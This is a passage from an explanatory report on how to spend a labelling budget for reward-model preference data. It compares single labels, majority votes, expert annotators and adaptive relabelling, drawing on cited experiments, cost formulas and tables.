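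The tasks were to decide whether a post is offensive, whether one sentence follows from another, what sentiment a sentence expresses, and which words in a news article answer a question. Chen and colleagues trained up to three models on each task, the largest with 750 million parameters. For reference, they also trained on 12,000 examples with the datasets' own combined labels, which would cost three to five times the budget. The scores below are averages over the models:

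| Task | 12,000 examples, one label | 4,000 examples, majority of three | 12,000 examples, combined labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 81.5 | 80.4 | 82.0 |
| Inference between sentences | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.6 |
| Sentiment | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 |
| Question answering | 28.6 | 26.9 | 30.1 |

Single labelling scored higher in all 11 combinations of task and model, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. Each score is an average over three training runs, and the standard deviation between runs was about 0.5 points on the first two tasks, 1.5 on sentiment and 4.5 on question answering. Any one of the gaps on sentiment or question answering could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why all 11 results favour single labelling.

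The last column helps separate the effect of label quality from the effect of the number of examples. Better labels on the same 12,000 examples raise scores by 0.5 to 1.5 points. Cutting the examples to a third, with labels of roughly the same quality, lowers scores by 1.6 to 3.2 points. On every task, the loss from fewer examples is at least twice the gain from cleaner labels. The earlier estimate for reward models, pieced together from unrelated experiments, was a gain of about one point from voting and at least 1.7 from the extra pairs.

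Preference pairs differ from these tasks in ways that could make majority voting either more or less useful. Questions about a news article usually have a right answer, so a vote can correct more errors there than on a matter of taste. But three votes between two responses always produce a winner, whereas three annotators choosing among four sentiments can each give a different answer, in which case Chen and colleagues picked one at random. The offensive language task is the closest match, with two options and room for honest disagreement, and it had the smallest average gap, 1.1 points. The experiment tested only majority votes, so it doesn't show how soft labels or separate labels would have done.

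### When the number of votes changes the target

Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, simulated one-vote and five-vote designs with budgets of 250, 500 and 1,250 judgements. They wanted to estimate how a category's frequency varies with features of a text, such as the platform it appeared on. With 500 judgements, the one-vote design covers 500 texts and the five-vote design covers 100. When the estimates used only the simulated human labels, the typical error in the estimated effects was 3.75 percentage points with one vote and 8.24 with five.

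Wang and Li warn that the two designs estimate different quantities, which complicates the apparent advantage of single labelling. Suppose 50% of annotators would call any given comment on one platform hateful, and 70% on another. Single labels would estimate a difference of 20 points. A majority of five would call 50% of comments hateful on the first platform and 84% on the second, a difference of 34 points. In the simulation, an effect of 0.24 under one vote became 0.34 under five.

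As a share of the typical size of the effects in each design, the error is about 23% with one vote and 35% with five. This somewhat favours single labelling, but it doesn't show which design is better overall, because the two have different targets. A developer faces the same choice of target when deciding whether a reward model should learn preference shares or majority verdicts.

If the target is the spread of opinion on each item, a second vote still helps much less than the first. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) predicted how one annotator would label the emotion in a line of dialogue, given other annotators' labels. On three datasets, the first extra vote reduced the logarithmic loss by 0.18 to 0.58. The reduction from the second was only a third to two fifths as large.

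### What the pair itself costs

So far, examples have been free. If making a pair costs c and one label costs l, a budget of B in money buys

n = B / (c + m × l)

pairs. Here are three invented cases with a budget of $10,000:

| Case | Cost of a pair (c) | Cost of a label (l) | Pairs with one label | Pairs with three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers written by a language model | $0.01 | $0.40 | 24,390 | 8,264 |
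| Answers about a long contract, judged by a lawyer | $0.01 | $60 | 167 | 56 |
| Two long runs of a coding agent, quick to judge | $40 | $2 | 238 | 217 |

Data are far more expensive in the second case than in the first, but repeated labelling is no more attractive. Every additional lawyer has to read the contract too, so collecting three labels per pair still cuts the number of pairs by two thirds. In the third case, the developer pays for the two runs once, however many people judge them, so collecting three labels per pair reduces the number of pairs by only 9%.

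A lawyer who has read a contract could also judge several pairs of answers about it, which spreads the reading time over more labels. But pairs that share a prompt add less variety. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) gives some evidence of this loss from a test on search engines. With a fixed number of relevance labels, rankings were better when the labels covered more queries with one relevant passage each than fewer queries with two to four. The extra labels were for different passages, so they correspond to extra pairs per prompt, not to repeated votes on one pair.

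To find where voting starts to pay, we can reuse the earlier exchange rate, in which a label with error rate e carries information proportional to (1 − 2e)². Dividing by the cost of a labelled pair gives the pair cost above which a majority of three is better value than one label:

| Error rate of one label | A vote of three pays if a pair costs more than |
|---|---|
| 5% | 9.0 labels |
| 18% | 2.0 labels |
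| 28% | 1.1 labels |
| 38% | 0.7 labels |

The summarisation data implied an error rate of about 18%, so voting would become worthwhile when making a pair costs twice as much as labelling it once. Each coding run cost 20 times as much as a label, which is well above every threshold in the table. The cost ratios for the short answers and the contract questions are far below all the thresholds.

Separate labels need a different calculation. If the labels on a pair have a correlation of ρ, the earlier formula for correlated labels implies that the number per pair with the most precision per dollar is

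m = √((c / l) × (1 − ρ) / ρ).

With ρ = 0.3, the best number for the coding runs is about seven labels per pair. For the other two cases, the formula gives a value far below 1, so one label per pair is best. Both calculations assume that new pairs are equally informative whatever their source, and ignore the benefit of varied text, so the true thresholds are probably somewhat higher.

### Experts, crowdworkers and careless workers

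Every pair in MultiPref has two labels from crowdworkers and two from experts, whom Kaufmann and colleagues describe as people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. The dataset would therefore allow a comparison of annotator pools, but no published experiment seems to have trained one reward model on the expert labels and another on the crowd labels.

Jha reports that the groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the pairs where each group agreed internally, but this may not reflect a difference between the groups. Suppose all four annotators came from a single pool in which 82% preferred the more popular response on every pair. When both groups of two agreed internally, they would still choose opposite winners about 9% of the time.

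Pairs with two votes for each response allow a better test. If expertise made no difference, the two crowdworkers would vote for the same response in a third of those pairs. A clearly larger share would mean that the groups have different preferences. The developer would then have to decide whose preferences the reward model should learn before deciding how many labels to buy.

Careless workers pose a different problem because the reward model should not learn from their labels. Repeated labels can help identify them, but majority voting makes poor use of that evidence. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulates three, five or seven votes per product, with some adversarial annotators. The Dawid and Skene method, which estimates each annotator's pattern of errors, recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than majority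 voting. Without the adversarial annotators, the advantage was 3.0 to 3.5 points.

A simpler scheme in the same simulation gave more weight to annotators who agreed with the consensus. With three votes per product, even the adversarial annotators ended up with nearly the maximum weight. Each vote was a third of the consensus the scheme scored it against, and that consensus was wrong on a fifth of the products.

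*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) reports that modelling annotators improves the trained classifier only when each item has enough labels. This result and the accuracy threshold of Khetan and colleagues are both reasons for having several people label some of the pairs when a pool may contain careless annotators, although the method of Khetan and colleagues can also rate annotators from single labels. A small shared set of pairs may be enough.

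### Mistakes that no vote removes

Majority voting makes labels more accurate when annotators make different mistakes, but less accurate when most of them make the same one. If one response contains a plausible falsehood and only 30% of the pool notices, a majority of three picks the better response 22% of the time and a majority of five only 16%.

Real crowd labels contain many shared errors. For *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) hired ten people to sort 3,000 news articles into four subjects. On average, they matched the reference label 74% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of articles that all ten got wrong would have been about 0.004, but the actual number was 89. Some of those reference labels may be wrong or debatable, since an article about a software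 company could be business or technology, but an eleventh vote would be unlikely to help either way.

Adding people from the same pool is therefore no substitute for using better judges. If errors are random and pairs are free, one label from an expert with a 10% error rate is worth 3.3 labels from crowdworkers with a 28% error rate, by the exchange rate. Five crowd votes on one pair would still leave an error rate of 14%. If the crowdworkers share a blind spot, the expert may be worth any price on the pairs it affects. It also makes sense to pay more for an expert when pairs are expensive, because a bad label wastes the cost of the pair.

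In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) measured how the best mix of cheap and costly labels changes with the budget on tasks with yes-or-no answers. Cheap labels came from a small language model and were priced at a notional $0.10 each, while correct labels were priced at $1. A larger model was trained first on the cheap labels and then on the correct ones.

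| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that should be cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With a very small budget, the developer can't buy enough correct labels for the model to learn much, so many cheap, rough labels work better. With a medium budget, the model soon learns most of what it can from cheap labels, and correct labels then add more per dollar. At $257, a mixture with 90% cheap labels spends roughly half the money on each kind. With a large budget, cheap labels are no longer worth buying.

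These thresholds come from one set of prices and models. In a further test on exam questions, 256 correct labels were enough to elicit most of a 70-billion-parameter model's knowledge, but even 1,024 were not reliably enough for an 8-billion-parameter model. A small language model's mistakes are also partly systematic, like those of annotators who share a weakness. Labels from cheap annotators who made only random mistakes should remain useful at larger budgets.

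A developer can also get better labels from the same annotators. In an experiment for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the same annotators checked three comparable sets of preference pairs. When they saw only the conversation and the two responses, their work raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. Adding notes on the task and instructions specific to each pair increased the gain to 1.1 points. The full protocol, which added search engines and other tools, increased it to 3.2 points. Careful checking takes longer, so part of this gain comes from paying more per label. But the extra money buys a better first judgement, and one annotator with a search engine can catch a plausible falsehood that three annotators without one would miss.

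### A second label only where it helps

Developers can vary the number of labels per pair. Chen and colleagues also labelled 10,000 examples once, trained a model, and bought two more labels for each of the 1,000 examples with the largest training loss, for the same total of 12,000 labels. On the four tasks, this targeted relabelling beat single labelling by 0.1 to 0.7 points on average, a difference within the variation between training runs.

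The results depended on how Chen and colleagues chose the 1,000 examples. When they picked them at random, their mid-sized model did worse than with single labelling on all four tasks. In the sentiment data, about 57% of the labels chosen by training loss differed from the reference. But single labelling with an extra layer that modelled label errors did about as well on two of the three classification tasks, without any second labels.

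On preference data, this procedure has a hidden bias toward what the reward model already predicts. Suppose 70% of the pool prefers the longer response on a set of similar pairs, and the reward model has learned this. The loss will then be large on pairs where the annotator chose the shorter response. If the developer buys two more labels for each of these pairs and takes a majority vote, the vote overturns about half of the original labels, and the longer response wins 85% of all pairs. With three labels on every pair, a majority vote would give 78%. The procedure rechecks only labels that disagree with the model, so it removes errors and minority preferences only among labels for the shorter response.

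Keeping the labels separate avoids this. For every 100 pairs, the developer would have 100 original labels, 70 of them for the longer response, plus 60 new labels, of which 42 on average favour the longer response. That makes 112 out of 160, or 70%.

*ActiveLab* (Goh and Mueller, 2023) scores labelled and unlabelled examples on the same scale, so that relabelling can be compared with labelling new examples. The score for a labelled example averages the classifier's probability for the current consensus label, the probability implied by each annotator's label, and a uniform probability over the possible answers, with the classifier and annotators weighted by how reliable they seem. An unlabelled example has no annotator labels, so its score depends on the classifier's probability for its most likely answer. The developer buys the next labels for the examples with the lowest scores.

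The next table applies the formula to preference pairs, assuming equal weights, a typical annotator who matches the consensus 80% of the time, and a classifier that gives A a probability of 0.7:

| Labels so far | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.60 |
| A | 0.67 |
| B | 0.53 |
| A, B | 0.55 |
| Two for A, two for B | 0.53 |
| Five for A, five for B | 0.52 |

The method sensibly gives priority to pairs whose label contradicts the classifier, then to new pairs, and then to pairs whose label agrees with it. But with only two options, an evenly divided pair never gets a high score, as the last two rows show, so the method can waste labels in the same way as the rule Sheng and colleagues tested. The problem is smaller with four or more options, because two popular answers already stand out from an even spread. Goh and Mueller tested tasks with four and ten classes. For preference pairs, a cap on the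 number of labels per pair would be a simple remedy.

In one test, Goh and Mueller trained classifiers to steer a robot from its sensor readings, using simulated annotators with different error rates. Allowing relabelling worked at least as well as labelling only new examples at every error rate, and they call relabelling vital when more than 20% of labels are wrong. However, relabelling may not explain all of the advantage, because the version without it used a different rule for choosing examples and had only 1,500 new examples to choose from.

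Totakura and colleagues tested the method on their real crowd labels, with accurate annotators costing more, and compared it with buying single labels on random texts from random annotators. The method was significantly better on consumer complaints (p below 0.01), but not on news articles (p = 0.08) or film plots (p = 0.19). The film plot result is surprising because annotators got about 44% of the plots wrong, far above the 20% at which relabelling is supposed to be vital. An older relabelling method did significantly better than random single labelling on the complaints and the film plots. With only three runs per method, it is uncertain which relabelling method is better, but neither gives a dependable gain on every task.

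A more modest form of adaptive labelling is to stop collecting labels for an item once its answer is clear. Kumar, Sandler and Varshavskaya (2024), in *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget*, simulated this with labellers of known accuracy, stopping when the probability of an image's leading answer passed a threshold. The error rate was about the same as for a majority vote of five labels, with an average of 2.75 labels per image from accurate labellers and 4.07 from less accurate ones.

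The same idea reduces the number of labels needed for a majority of three. If the first two annotators agree, the third cannot change the result, so the developer needs only 2 + 2e(1 − e) labels per pair on average, where e is the error rate. At an 18% error rate, that is 2.3 labels instead of 3. By the earlier exchange rate, matching 10,000 error-free labels would then take about 33,400 labels instead of 43,700. Single labelling would need 24,400, so stopping early closes about half the gap when pairs are free. Stopping early also lowers the pair cost above which voting is the better use of the budget, from the price of 2.0 labels to that of about 0.9.
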